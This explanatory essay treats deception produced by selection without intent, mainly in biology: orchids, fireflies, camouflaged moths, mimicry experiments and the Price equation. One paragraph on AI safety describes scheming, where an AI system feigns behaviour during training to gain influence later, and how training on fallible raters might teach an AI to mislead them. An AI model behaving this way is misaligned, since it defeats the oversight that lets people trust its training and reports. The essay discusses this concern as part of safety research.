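# Deception that arises from selection without intent, in nature, institutions and AI training

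## What is deception without intent, and how is it told from planned deception?

Deception without intent occurs when one party misleads another without anyone intending it. Biologists find it in plants, insects, fish and birds, and something like it may occur in schools and firms that reward people for hitting a numerical target. The usual explanation is that selection spreads a misleading trait or habit because the mistakes it causes benefit whatever carries it. It is less clear whether selection can do this by itself or needs particular traits or habits to act on and particular victims.

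Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* are a standard example of deception without intent. Their flowers look and smell like female bees, and male bees try to mate with them. The male gains nothing, but he picks up pollen and carries it to the next flower that fools him. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022), a survey of deception across the living world, calls this Pouyannian mimicry, the technical term for a flower's resemblance to a pollinator's mate.

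An orchid has no brain, so it cannot want the bee to believe anything. Flowers in each generation differed a little, and those that happened to attract more male bees spread more pollen and left more descendants, which inherited the same shape and scent. After enough generations, the flowers closely resembled female bees, though no step in the process was planned.

This is selection in the broad sense, meaning any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of their effects. The variants may be orchids, sales techniques or anything else that differs and can persist. A variant's fitness is how strongly a given selection process tends to keep or copy it, so a fit variant need not be healthy, truthful or good for its neighbours. The receiver is whoever reads a signal or an appearance and acts on it, which is the male bee in this case and may be a predator, a parent or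 a customer in others. The orchid is the mimic and the female bee is its model.

"Signal" has a narrower meaning in biology than in ordinary speech. On a widely used definition, a signal is an act or structure that changes what another organism does, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response evolved too. A cue also provides information, but it did not evolve to do so. For example, day length is a cue to spring for plants that flower when the days lengthen. A good part of the argument over how to define deception depends on this distinction.

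### Definitions of biological deception

Biologists can't ask animals what they intend, so most have defined deception by who benefits and who is harmed. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out the common core of these definitions: a signal carries false information, the sender benefits, and the receiver acts in a way that is worse for it than what it would have done had it known the truth. Their recurring example is a predatory firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and *Photinus* females on the ground flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answering flash and eat the males that come down to it.

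The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea of false information exact. For a signal m and a state of the world q, the information that m carries about q is

I(m, q) = log2( P(q | m) / P(q) )

where P(q) is the probability of q before the signal and P(q | m) its probability given the signal. The quantity is zero when the signal makes no difference. A signal carries misinformation when it lowers the probability of the state that actually holds or raises the probability of one that does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a given patch of grass holds a *Photinus* female one time in ten, but nine times in ten when the right flash comes out of it. The flash then carries log2(0.9 / 0.1), or about 3.2 bits, in favour of a *Photinus* female. On the remaining occasions a *Photuris* is flashing, and the same 3.2 bits point to a female who is not there.

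A signal is deceptive if the receiver's actual response systematically leaves the sender better off, and the receiver worse off, than the response that would serve the receiver best if it knew the true state. For example, the *Photuris* female eats instead of going hungry, and the male dies instead of flying on.

These conditions distinguish deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call also spreads misinformation, but nobody would call it a cheat. If a person made a similar mistake, we could say that they didn't mean to mislead anyone. A biologist who doesn't appeal to intent needs another way to mark the difference, and a systematic benefit to the sender is the obvious candidate.

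Artiga and Paternotte think it is wrong to define deception in terms of signals, first because many deceivers send none. Passion flowers carry spots that look like butterfly eggs, and butterflies avoid laying where eggs already seem to be. A cichlid fish of Lake Malawi lies as if dead and attacks the scavengers that come to feed. These tricks work because they trigger responses that the deceived animals evolved for something other than the deceiver.

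Artiga and Paternotte also object to requiring that the sender gain and the receiver lose. A bird that passes over a twig-like insect loses nothing if the next branch is full of caterpillars, yet the insect has still fooled it. Among people, they cite an experiment in which a fair number of participants told a lie that left them a little worse off and someone else much better off. For animals they have to invent such cases, such as a monkey that spots an unfamiliar predator, gives the alarm call for a different one, and saves its relatives at some risk to itself. They admit that they found no real case in nature in which deception benefits the receiver or harms the deceiver. Their objection is therefore stronger against a general theory of deception than against the practice of field biologists, who can still use gains and losses as a guide to where deception is likely.

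Their replacement is a functional account, in which a state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming a receiver, or of keeping a particular piece of information from it, and succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump, because only the pumping explains why there are hearts. The *Photuris* flash exists because it misled males in the past, so misleading them is its function. Alarm calls exist because they were mostly accurate, so the capuchin's false alarm is an error. In humans, an intention can supply the function, so the same definition covers lies.

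Because functions depend on history, a new trait cannot be deceptive when it first appears. Suppose a mutation suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing call. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter defines deception by how a signaller departs from the population's normal usage, so he would call this deception at once if senders gain and receivers lose. Artiga and Paternotte call it a collective mistake until the misleading effect becomes part of the reason the trait persists. Recent selection is enough to give a trait a function, which answers the possible objection that arms races between deceivers and their victims end deceptive traits too soon for them to acquire one. A trait can owe its present frequency to its misleading effect even if it will be gone in a thousand generations.

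The word "misinformation" was a harder problem. If it means raising the probability of something untrue, as in Skyrms's formula, almost any signal that is less than fully informative qualifies. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. Seeing a monarch raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, which is untrue, but a bird that leaves it alone has made no real mistake. If "misinformation" instead means false belief, insects may be impossible to deceive, since it is doubtful that they have beliefs.

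Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, propose that deception is one kind of mimicry, whereas people usually think of mimicry as one kind of deception. A trait mimics a model's trait when its function is to put the receiver in the same representational state as the model would, by partly copying the model. It is deceptive when that state has false content. A representational state, as they use the term, is any inner state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, and it requires no concepts. The male bee at the orchid is deceived because it is in the state that a female bee would cause, and there is no female bee. The bird facing a monarch merely can't tell which of two nasty butterflies it has found, so it isn't deceived.

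A mimic need not copy anything that exists. One moth caterpillar resembles a snake without resembling any particular species of snake, and Artiga and Paternotte treat a human lie in the same way, as a copy of what an honest speaker would have said, even if nobody has ever said it. This may stretch the word "mimicry" too far, and they concede that working biologists may want a stricter term. Another drawback is that, on their account, receivers without representational states cannot be deceived, which leaves it in doubt whether bacteria can deceive one another.

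Recent philosophical work has extended the functional account to people who mislead without meaning to. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils. Wide pupils may attract people because they normally accompany sexual arousal, a link nobody knew about at the time. If so, the women wanted to look beautiful and succeeded by giving a false impression they were unaware of. The *Photuris* female is in a similar position, since flashing gets her food and the male's mistake is only the means. The Venetian example depends on a conjecture about pupils, but the same pattern can occur wherever a practice survives in a trade or profession because it misleads customers, while everyone who follows it thinks only of the reward.

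### Whether deception requires intent

Many philosophers hold the traditional view that one party deceives another only if it intends the other to form a false belief, so a mirage can mislead travellers but not deceive them. This view fits the way people assign blame, and it separates deception from error without appealing to evolutionary history. Giving someone the wrong train time is deception if done on purpose and a mistake if done in good faith.

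A definition that requires intent leaves out most of what biologists call deception. Artiga and Paternotte argue that, as a matter of charity, a definition should not imply that nearly everyone in a field is confused about its subject. This is not decisive, because biologists could be speaking loosely, as they do when they call a gene selfish. Another of their arguments seems better. It is often impossible to tell whether a monkey or ape intends to deceive, so a definition that requires intent leaves those cases unclassified until someone solves a very hard problem about animal minds.

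The choice of definition also determines which evidence is relevant. If deception requires intent, selection can produce it only by first producing a mind that plans it, and the orchid is irrelevant. If a misleading function is enough, the orchid is relevant, and the open questions are how often selection produces such functions and under what conditions. The harm to the victim may well be the same whether or not anyone planned to mislead, but the remedies differ. One can threaten or persuade a planner, while a trait that spreads because it misleads will keep spreading until misleading no longer gives it an advantage.

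Functional deception is a trait or behaviour that persists because it causes receivers to err, whether or not anyone intends it. Intentional deception is misleading someone on purpose, which requires the deceiver to represent what the target believes or will believe. A behaviour can be both, such as a swindler's patter that he uses on purpose and has kept because it works.

### Whether camouflage counts

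A moth the colour of bark and an insect the shape of a twig both escape birds, and people call both camouflage. The moth's method is usually called background matching, and the bird never notices it. The insect's method is usually called masquerade, because the bird may well see the insect but take it for a twig. The biologist Richard Vane-Wright distinguished a failure of awareness from a mistaken identification. Enrique Font, another biologist, later used this distinction to separate hiding from mimicry, and Artiga and Paternotte also take it up.

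Masquerade fits every definition above that does not require signals. Background matching is harder to classify. In 2017 Artiga and Paternotte counted withholding information as deception, so they included it. By 2023 they had narrowed their definition to producing or maintaining a false state in the receiver, which excludes merely preventing a true one. A bird that has inspected the trunk and concluded that it holds no prey has a false state, which the moth's colouring maintains. A bird that flies past without forming any view about the trunk has only failed to notice the moth. On this reading the same moth deceives the first bird but only hides from the second, though Artiga and Paternotte remark that little seems to depend on the distinction.

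Whether hiding counts as deception matters somewhat more for the question of what selection can produce. An animal can hide just by resembling its background, and hidden animals are everywhere. If they all counted, deception would look almost universal because of cases in which no receiver mistook one thing for another. A stricter reading is therefore safer. Masquerade is functional deception, and background matching is concealment unless there is reason to think that the receiver has drawn a false conclusion. Some animals will be borderline cases, such as a sea slug that looks like the sponge it eats. It is hidden from a fish that ignores sponges and disguised from a fish that avoids them.

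### Mitchell's four levels

In 1986, the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a scale of deception that runs from the orchid to the human liar. Its levels differ in what it takes to change the deceiver's behaviour. *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) describes the scale in detail.

- Level one: the deceiver always looks or acts the same way, and nothing the receiver does can alter this within the deceiver's lifetime. Only selection over generations can. The plant that resembles a bee belongs here, along with butterflies whose wingtips look like the head of a predator.
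- Level two: the behaviour is still inborn, but something the receiver does sets it off. An anglerfish moves its worm-like lure only when prey is near. Mantis shrimps that have just moulted, and are too soft to fight, spread their forelimbs at an intruder as if they could.
- Level three: the deceiver learns from results. A dog that once got extra petting for a sore foot may go on limping when people are around.
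- Level four: the deceiver plans, adjusts the plan to what the receiver has done and is doing, and means to mislead.

According to Courtland, a deceiver at level four represents the receiver's state of mind and tries to change it. At the lower levels, the receiver might as well be a complicated machine with buttons to press. The limping dog has learned that limping gets a response from its owner, but it need not have any view about what its owner thinks is wrong with its foot.

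Intentional deception, as defined above, begins only at level four. Learned deception is still functional deception, but it comes from a faster selection process. Of the many things the dog tried, limping persisted because it was rewarded. An animal can therefore acquire a new deceptive habit within its lifetime and use it for a purpose without intending to deceive.

### The evidence for planning

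Learned tricks and planned ones can look identical from outside, so researchers argue mostly about the border between levels three and four. Courtland borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog wants the chair that its owner is sitting in. It scratches at the front door, the owner gets up to let it out, and the dog runs back and takes the chair. The dog may have wanted its owner to believe that it needed to go out, or it may simply have learned that scratching the door gets the owner out of the chair. The second explanation doesn't require the dog to have any beliefs about what its owner believes.

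Courtland argues that variety in the dog's behavior would rule out the simpler explanation, that it had only learned a trick that works. If scratching stopped working and the dog ran to the window and growled at nothing, it would be pursuing the same end by a new route, as if it understood what the scratching had been for. But a single new trick may be chance, and a trick repeated often enough to exclude chance may have been learned. Only a controlled experiment, in which the means keep changing and the deceptive end stays fixed, can distinguish planning from both chance and learning.

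Courtland borrows a made-up example from the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. A low-ranking monkey sees a falling rock scatter the others from a waterhole. If it later pushes a rock down, it may have learned only that rocks clear waterholes. If it instead hides behind the cliff and makes an alarming noise, it seems to have understood that the others fled because they were afraid. Courtland would also want to see it use fear for other purposes, such as guarding food. He stresses that these are standards for evidence, and that an animal might deceive on purpose without ever meeting them. Even the monkey that makes the noise leaves some doubt, since it could know that others are afraid without knowing what they believe.

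Researchers therefore look for flexibility, sensitivity to who is watching, and success in situations new to the animal. Two bodies of work on birds show how much researchers can infer from these signs.

Plovers nest on open ground. When a predator approaches, a parent may flutter slowly away, dragging a wing or its tail and sometimes calling. Once the predator is far enough from the nest, the bird stops feigning and flies off. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* groups this behavior with other feigned injuries and illnesses. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau tested what drives the display in field experiments on piping plovers and Wilson's plovers. People walked towards eggs or chicks while observers recorded which way the bird moved as it displayed, whether it watched the intruder, and what it did when the intruder changed course. The birds generally moved in directions that would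 draw a follower away from the eggs or chicks. They looked back, and if the person didn't follow, they tended to come closer again or display more intensely.

In another experiment, people walked past at a distance, looking either towards the nesting area or away from it. The plovers stayed off their nests longer when people looked towards it. Ristau also had one person act dangerously, by approaching the nest and searching, while another, dressed differently, walked past. The plovers later reacted more strongly to the person who had approached.

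An older and much simpler explanation is that the display is automatic. *Evolution of Distraction Display Behavior in Birds* (Davis 1990) collects reasons to think this is true of at least some species. Wheatears went on displaying after their nest and eggs had gone, and a ringed plover displayed over a strange egg in its nest. Both observations are hard to explain if the birds were thinking about how to save their young. However, these are not the birds Ristau studied, and a bird could easily have both an inborn urge to display and skill at steering the display. Davis also mentions a killdeer, a North American plover, that flew in the face of a grazing cow or horse but feigned injury to lead a dog away. An automatic rule with one response to grazing animals and another to predators would produce this behavior, even though it looks shrewd.

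Šekrst places the broken-wing act at level two, among the inborn responses that a receiver triggers. Ristau's results suggest that this is too low for her plovers, because they learned which person to fear. But she claims only that the bird wants the intruder away from the nest, not that it wants the intruder to believe anything. Even if she is right that the plover acts with a purpose, and although its display misleads, there is still no evidence that it intends to mislead.

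Scrub-jays, which hide food and steal it from each other, have impressed researchers more. In an experiment Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published in 2001, jays hid food either while another jay watched or with the other bird's view blocked, and later recovered it in private. Jays that had stolen from other birds' stores moved food to new places during this private session, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had seen others hide food but had never stolen any did not do this.

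Emery and Clayton concluded that the jays related their own experience as thieves to the chance of a future theft. The result has two of the features that point to planning. The jays' re-hiding depended on who had been watching and happened after the watcher had gone, so no bird in view could have triggered it. The groups differed in their experience of stealing, which gives no practice at re-hiding. Re-hiding also puts a would-be thief in a false state by the 2023 definition, because the thief remembers the food where it no longer is.

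Simpler explanations are still possible. A jay might follow a rule such as "move whatever you hid while another bird was present", which it starts using only after some experience of theft. Following this rule requires remembering a particular occasion but not understanding what the watcher knows. In 2012, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on a computer model of a jay in which stress raises a general urge to hide food and memory sometimes fails. The simulated bird re-hid food in much the same way as real jays. James Thom and Clayton tested the model's main assumption. They again found that jays preferentially moved food that another bird had watched them hide, but they found no sign that stress made jays hide more. This counts against the stress explanation but not against the behavioural rule. The jays remain a serious candidate for planned deception,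 but the evidence is not conclusive.

### Three claims about selection

Clever birds are hard to classify, but the question about selection doesn't depend on classifying them. It concerns what happens when nobody plans anything, and people confuse at least three different answers to it.

- The possibility claim: selection can produce deception where no one intends it.
- The regularity claim: selection tends to produce deception wherever receivers' errors are rewarded and seldom caught.
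- The sufficiency claim: selection pressure is enough by itself, whatever the starting material and whatever the receivers do.

Anyone who accepts the functional definition should accept the possibility claim on the basis of the orchid alone. The regularity claim needs different evidence, because a collection of striking mimics doesn't show how many species had the same opportunity and did not become deceptive. The sufficiency claim is the boldest and the easiest to refute, since it would take only one well-documented case in which deception would have been advantageous but did not appear, either because the necessary variation was missing or because receivers learned to detect it.

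Whether deception is planned or arises from selection matters in practice to AI safety researchers. Much of their concern is about scheming, in which an AI system deliberately pretends during training or testing in order to gain influence later. It is disputed whether present systems intend to do this. But training also keeps some behaviours and discards others according to their effects, often on human raters. Because raters make mistakes, an AI system might learn to mislead them even if it cannot scheme.

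## How does natural selection produce mimicry and camouflage?

The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates first published the idea that selection can make one species look like another in 1862. He had spent eleven years collecting insects in the Amazon basin. Among swarms of slow, gaudy butterflies he kept finding a few that looked the same but belonged to a different family. Birds seemed to leave the common species alone, and Bates supposed that it tasted bad. The rare ones were probably edible, and he thought that birds avoided them because they mistook them for the common species. In districts where the common butterflies had different colours, the rare ones often did too. He concluded that insect-eating animals had destroyed the least convincing varieties in each place, generation after generation, until mostly close copies of the local distasteful species remained.

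Biologists call it Batesian mimicry when a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one. Bates inferred the selection from its results and had no experiment showing that predators mistook one species for the other. Later researchers have done such experiments, and a few have tracked the resulting change over successive generations.

### How a misleading trait spreads

In a population of green caterpillars living among brown twigs, a few will be slightly browner than the rest. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in mating produce such differences all the time, most of them useless. Birds hunt quickly and often in poor light, and now and then one mistakes a brownish caterpillar for a twig and passes over it. That caterpillar is more likely to become a moth and breed, and its young tend to be brownish too, so the next generation is a little browner on average.

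The process then repeats from a new starting point. A bump that resembles a bud would do little to hide a bright green caterpillar, but on a brown one it may cause birds to make a few more mistakes, so a mutation that produces it now has a chance of spreading. If the birds also get better at finding caterpillars, a resemblance that once worked will stop working unless it improves. Over many generations, these small gains can add up to an insect that is hard to find even on a twig held in the hand.

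The process can fail at several points. If every caterpillar is the same green, selection has no color differences to act on. If the birds hunt by smell, brown caterpillars die as often as green ones. If the young don't resemble their parents, the survivors' coloring is lost in the next generation. Luck matters too, since a bird may happen to eat the only brownish caterpillar in the bush before the caterpillar breeds.

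### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, such as how brown it is, and z̄ is the population average. Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. An individual's fitness, w, is in this case its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average fitness.

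Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. We divide by w̄, the average fitness, because only relative success changes the make-up of a population. One extra offspring makes a much larger difference when most parents leave one than when most leave a hundred.

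The last term, E(w Δz), covers transmission. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. The term averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. It is zero if offspring match their parents on average.

In a hypothetical population of 100 moths, 20 are camouflaged (z = 1) and 80 are visible (z = 0). Birds eat half the visible moths before they can breed and none of the camouflaged ones. Each survivor leaves four young and, for simplicity, needs no mate.

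| | Camouflaged | Visible | All moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Trait value, z | 1 | 0 | 0.2 on average |
| Survivors | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Offspring per parent, w | 4 | 2 | 2.4 on average |
| Total offspring | 80 | 160 | 240 |

The average of w times z is (20 × 4 × 1 + 80 × 2 × 0) / 100, or 0.8. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 2.4 × 0.2, leaves a covariance of 0.32, and dividing that by 2.4 gives 0.133. The camouflaged share should therefore rise from 20 to 33.3 per cent. A direct count gives the same share, since 80 of the 240 young are camouflaged.

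If instead one in ten of the camouflaged moths' young is visible, Δz for those parents is −0.1, and the transmission term is (0.2 × 4 × −0.1) / 2.4, or −0.033. The camouflaged share then rises to only 30 per cent. If four in ten were visible, the two terms would cancel, and the share would stay at 20 per cent even though the birds kept making the same mistakes.

If moths inherit their colouring faithfully, the ratio of camouflaged to visible moths doubles every generation. The camouflaged share rises from 20 per cent to 33, 50, 67 and then 80, and passes 99 per cent in the ninth generation. A modest number of mistakes by predators can transform a population quickly if they recur.

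The equation holds for any trait. The figures would be the same if the 20 moths had survived because they were poisonous or fast. The example is about camouflage only because the covariance comes from birds overlooking some moths and finding others. To show that selection produced a misleading trait, a biologist therefore has to show that receivers' errors account for the difference in survival.

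### Blue jays and digital moths

Many wild moths have only one generation a year, so watching their camouflage evolve takes a long time. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, avoided this delay by having real birds hunt digital moths on a computer screen. The moths were grey triangles about 6 mm high on a speckled grey background. Each had a 117-byte chromosome that determined the position, shape and brightness of its wing patches.

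Four hand-reared blue jays saw one display at a time, and half the displays held no moth. A jay got a food pellet for pecking a moth, and if it found none, it pecked a green circle to move on.

Each generation had 200 moths, and after the jays had hunted for a day, a program bred the next generation from them. A moth that the jays had missed was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they had found. Among the found moths, those that took longer to find had a small advantage. Each offspring combined two parents' chromosomes, and each bit had a 0.3 per cent chance of flipping. Bond and Kamil ran the process three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

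They measured camouflage by how closely a moth's shades of grey matched those of the background. The moths' score on this index began at 0.47 and averaged 0.60 over the last five generations. The birds found 92 per cent of the least camouflaged moths but 76 per cent of the most camouflaged.

Moths also became a little more cryptic in 200 control lines, where the program chose parents at random, because the starting population happened to be less cryptic than random breeding produces in the long run. But all three lines that the jays hunted ended significantly more cryptic than the controls.

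The moths also became more varied. Jays seem to search for the features of whatever they have just found, so they were more likely to miss a well-hidden moth if it looked unlike the last one they had caught. This gave unusual moths an advantage over common ones. Bond and Kamil also ran lines in which the program applied similar selection for camouflage, regardless of how common each pattern was. Those moths ended up better hidden but less varied than the ones the jays hunted, so the outcome depended on how the jays searched as well as on how well they could see.

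Background matching counts as concealment unless the receiver has drawn a false conclusion, and these jays may have drawn one. A jay that pecked the green circle while a moth was on the screen had looked at the display and then responded as it would to an empty one. The larger limitation is that Bond and Kamil wrote the breeding rule themselves, so their experiment shows that birds' errors can drive the evolution of camouflage, but not how strongly wild birds select for it.

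### The peppered moth

Britain's peppered moths come in a pale, speckled form and a dark one, and a single gene determines which. The dark form, which appears to come from one mutation, spread in the nineteenth century as soot blackened the trees. It has declined rapidly since about 1970 as the air has become cleaner.

Experiments in the 1950s suggested that birds were the cause. Critics later objected that researchers had put moths on tree trunks, where they might not normally rest, and had released them in unnaturally large numbers. The biologist Michael Majerus designed a six-year experiment to meet these objections, but he died in 2009 before publishing the results. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed them in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

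Majerus worked in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he released one moth into each of 12 net sleeves around randomly chosen branches, and he took the sleeves away before dawn, once the moths had settled. If a moth was gone four hours after sunrise, he counted it as eaten. In all, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths disappeared (21 per cent), compared with 100 of the 342 dark ones (29 per cent).

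After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth was about 9 per cent less likely than a pale moth to survive the day (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 16 per cent). In traps nearby, the dark form fell from 12 per cent of the catch in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007. Moths live for several days, so the daily difference in survival adds up and is large enough to explain this decline.

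The weakest step is the assumption that missing moths had died. Majerus watched through binoculars and saw birds of nine species take about a quarter of the moths that disappeared. Peppered moths also rarely fly by day unless disturbed, so few are likely to have left. He answered the objection about tree trunks by climbing trees and recording where 135 wild moths had settled. About a third were on trunks and about half on side branches. In a separate experiment, bats showed no significant preference between dark and pale moths, which makes it less likely that something other than the birds' eyesight caused the difference in survival.

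Because the garden was unpolluted, the experiment measured selection against dark moths, not their earlier rise on sooty bark, for which the evidence is older. It still shows the role of the receiver, because the same dark wings that hid a moth in one century exposed it in the next. Selection also couldn't spread the dark form until a mutation had produced it, however black the trees became.

### Whether a poor copy is worth having

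A single mutation can darken a wing, but it can't turn a fly into a convincing mimic of a wasp. Selection can build that resemblance gradually only if a poor copy is already better than none. The zoologist St George Mivart raised this objection against Darwin in 1871, and it was hard to test because most of the intermediate forms don't exist.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, made models of the missing intermediate forms between flies and wasps. They scanned real insects, used software to blend them, and printed the results in full colour. One series ran from an ordinary fly to the common wasp in steps of 25 per cent.

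Wild great tits in a Cambridge wood then learned to feed from small dishes with printed insects on the lids. Dishes with a fly held a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. At first the birds had no preference. After three weeks, 88 per cent of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder had flies. Taylor and colleagues then added the intermediate insects, all with mealworms underneath. The longer the birds left a dish unopened, the more protection its insect had.

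After about ten days, the tits could tell the full wasp from even the 75 per cent wasp, which looked more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does. But they still left the 75 per cent wasps until later than the insects that were half wasp or less. Better copies therefore got more protection, and even the best had room to improve, so selection by birds like these would keep refining the mimic.

Other predators made coarser distinctions. Praying mantises treated an insect that was half wasp much as they treated a full wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same. Jumping spiders did so only when the insect was at least 75 per cent wasp. Newly hatched chicks attended most to colour, then to size, and less to shape and pattern. These differences could explain why so many hoverflies are mediocre mimics. If mantises are the main predators, a hoverfly gains little from looking more than half like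 a wasp.

The invertebrate samples were small, with only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders. A tit that opened a wasp dish lost only a little time, but a real wasp can sting, so wild birds may be warier of insects that might be wasps than the tits in the experiment were. Because the printed insects could not breed, the experiment measured the selection that predators would impose on each form, and the evolution that would follow is an inference.

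Bates's observation that mimics vary with their local models applies to the Mediterranean ant *Camponotus lateralis*, which has three colour forms that each resemble an unpalatable ant living in the same area. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026) offered 25 wall lizards the unpalatable ants along with accurate and inaccurate mimics. They concluded that the resemblance is Batesian mimicry.

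### Sensory biases as a starting point

The first step toward mimicry is easier if receivers already respond to a trait the future mimic happens to have. This existing tendency is called a sensory bias. Some biases are useful responses that evolved for another purpose, and some are side effects of the way eyes, ears or noses work.

The scent of *Ophrys* orchids depends on a bias that is useful to the bees. The early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, attracts males of a solitary bee, *Andrena nigroaenea*. Its flowers give off many compounds, and in 1999 Florian Schiestl and others identified the ones that mattered by using a male bee's antenna as a detector. A gas chromatograph separates a scent into its components, which come out one after another. Part of the stream goes to an ordinary chemical detector and part passes over the antenna, where electrodes record whether its smell cells respond.

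The antenna responded to 14 compounds shared by the orchid and the female bee. Schiestl (2005) explains in *On the success of a swindle* that these are simple waxes that many plants produce, and that they attract males only when mixed in particular proportions. The orchid therefore needed no unusual compounds to match the female bee, only the right proportions of common ones.

In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000) tested whether the compounds attracted the males by putting synthetic versions on dummies. The waxes are alkanes and alkenes, which differ in that an alkene has a double bond between two carbon atoms. Blends of alkenes made males approach and pounce significantly more often. Alkanes alone worked no better than an unscented dummy, but alkanes and alkenes together worked best.

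Plants also use these substances in the waxy layer that keeps them from drying out. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, asked whether alkene production first evolved in *Ophrys* to attract male bees or was inherited from its ancestors. They analysed the flowers of 20 orchid species and found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of them. When they mapped the results onto a family tree, alkene production appeared to be older than sexual deception.

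But the amounts differ greatly. A single lip (the large lower petal) of *Ophrys sphegodes* carried about 380 nanograms of alkenes, while a lip of the early purple orchid, which relies on female bees looking for food, carried less than 2. The four species that depend mainly on male bees had significantly more alkenes, and more kinds of them, than the other species. Two of the four belong to the genus *Serapias*, whose flowers give male bees a place to sleep, so a plant can exploit the males' attraction to alkenes without mimicking a mate.

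The mimicry therefore probably began with an ancestral orchid that had a little alkene in its wax, when male bees already responded to alkenes because females smell of them. Selection would then have increased the amounts and adjusted the proportions. The males keep the response because it usually leads them to a female, at least while deceptive flowers are not too common. Selection had both the alkenes and the males' response to act on before any deception began, so the orchid is poor evidence for the sufficiency claim.

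Because selection acts on the response a mimic gets, the mimic can exaggerate the features it copies. Flowers of the Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* are larger than the female wasps they imitate and produce up to 100 times as much of the attractive scent. Biologists call an exaggerated version that works like this a supernormal stimulus. The exaggeration makes the flower a less accurate copy, but a flower that attracts more male wasps leaves more descendants.

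Patterns on butterfly wings may exploit a side effect of how animals see movement. Jolyon Troscianko of the University of Exeter and colleagues studied this possibility in a 2026 *Nature* paper. According to a news report on the study, *蝴蝶翅膀图案令捕食者迷惑* (赵, 2026), they compared high-speed film of real butterflies with computer-generated butterflies that had no markings. The natural patterns produced more misleading motion signals as the wings beat. The team also simulated 757 wing patterns from 397 European species and found that features such as high-contrast vertical stripes and single bands strengthened the effect.

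Researchers had people try to catch filmed butterflies by touching a screen, in 3,000 trials. People's strikes landed further behind butterflies whose patterns simulations had rated as more confusing. Конюхов reports in *Движущиеся крылья бабочек ввели хищников в заблуждение* (2026) that a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, independently produced patterns like the natural ones.

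The pattern misleads the hunter about where the butterfly is without making the butterfly look like anything else, so there is no model. Whether this is functional deception depends on whether the patterns persist because they mislead hunters. Wing patterns can also attract mates or warn predators, and the experiment used people at a screen in place of birds. The researchers suggest only that misleading predators in flight may be part of the reason the patterns evolved.

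### Fireflies that answer other species

Receivers' existing responses matter just as much when the mimic's trait is a behaviour. Naturalists had only suspected the *Photuris* female's trick until James Lloyd confirmed it while searching for *Photinus* females. In *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, Lloyd (1965) describes imitating *Photinus* males with a pocket torch and waiting for an answering flash. On five occasions the answer came from *Photuris*.

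The timing of the reply identifies a *Photinus* female, and it differs between species. In Virginia a *Photuris* female answered after 5.5 seconds, the delay of the local *Photinus ignitus* at that temperature. In Illinois another answered after 2.2 seconds, the right delay for *Photinus pyralis*. In Florida Lloyd watched one female for half an hour as she answered twelve passing males. Most came within a metre of her, after which she stopped replying. One landed close by, and after a few more flashes Lloyd turned on his light and found her holding and chewing him.

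Lloyd guessed that the habit began with *Photuris* females catching males of species whose signals already resembled their own. If so, a female giving her own species' reply would sometimes have attracted the wrong male and eaten him, and selection could then have improved the match. This is plausible, but five field observations can't confirm it, and Lloyd didn't measure whether the behaviour is inherited or how it affects the number of young a female leaves. He saw the Florida female dim her flashes as males approached, so she was adjusting her behaviour to theirs. An inborn rule would be enough to explain that, though some sort of purpose is harder to exclude in an animal with a brain.

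### Why a plant is the cleanest case

An orchid has no brain, so it can't intend to deceive or learn from a visit that failed. If its scent matches what male insects respond to, the match must have come from the success of earlier flowers. Digital moths and simple robots can't intend anything either, but unlike orchids, they breed by rules that people wrote.

The deception also harms the wasps. *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (2002) reports that female wasps near deceptive orchids attracted fewer males than they did without orchids nearby, and none of those males tried to mate. The orchid benefits while the wasps lose chances to mate, so the case meets even those definitions of deception that require the sender to benefit and the receiver to suffer.

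About a third of orchid species attract pollinators without giving them any reward, most often by looking as though they offer food, and Schiestl notes that this has evolved repeatedly in separate lineages. Darwin examined many orchids and confirmed that they had no nectar, yet he found it "utterly incredible" that bees would keep visiting them. *The Flower That Stole A Fig’s Identity* (Shanahan, 2026) describes another mimic, a Thai climber in the milkweed subfamily whose flower looks so much like a fig that the botanists who found it almost abandoned it, thinking it was a fig.

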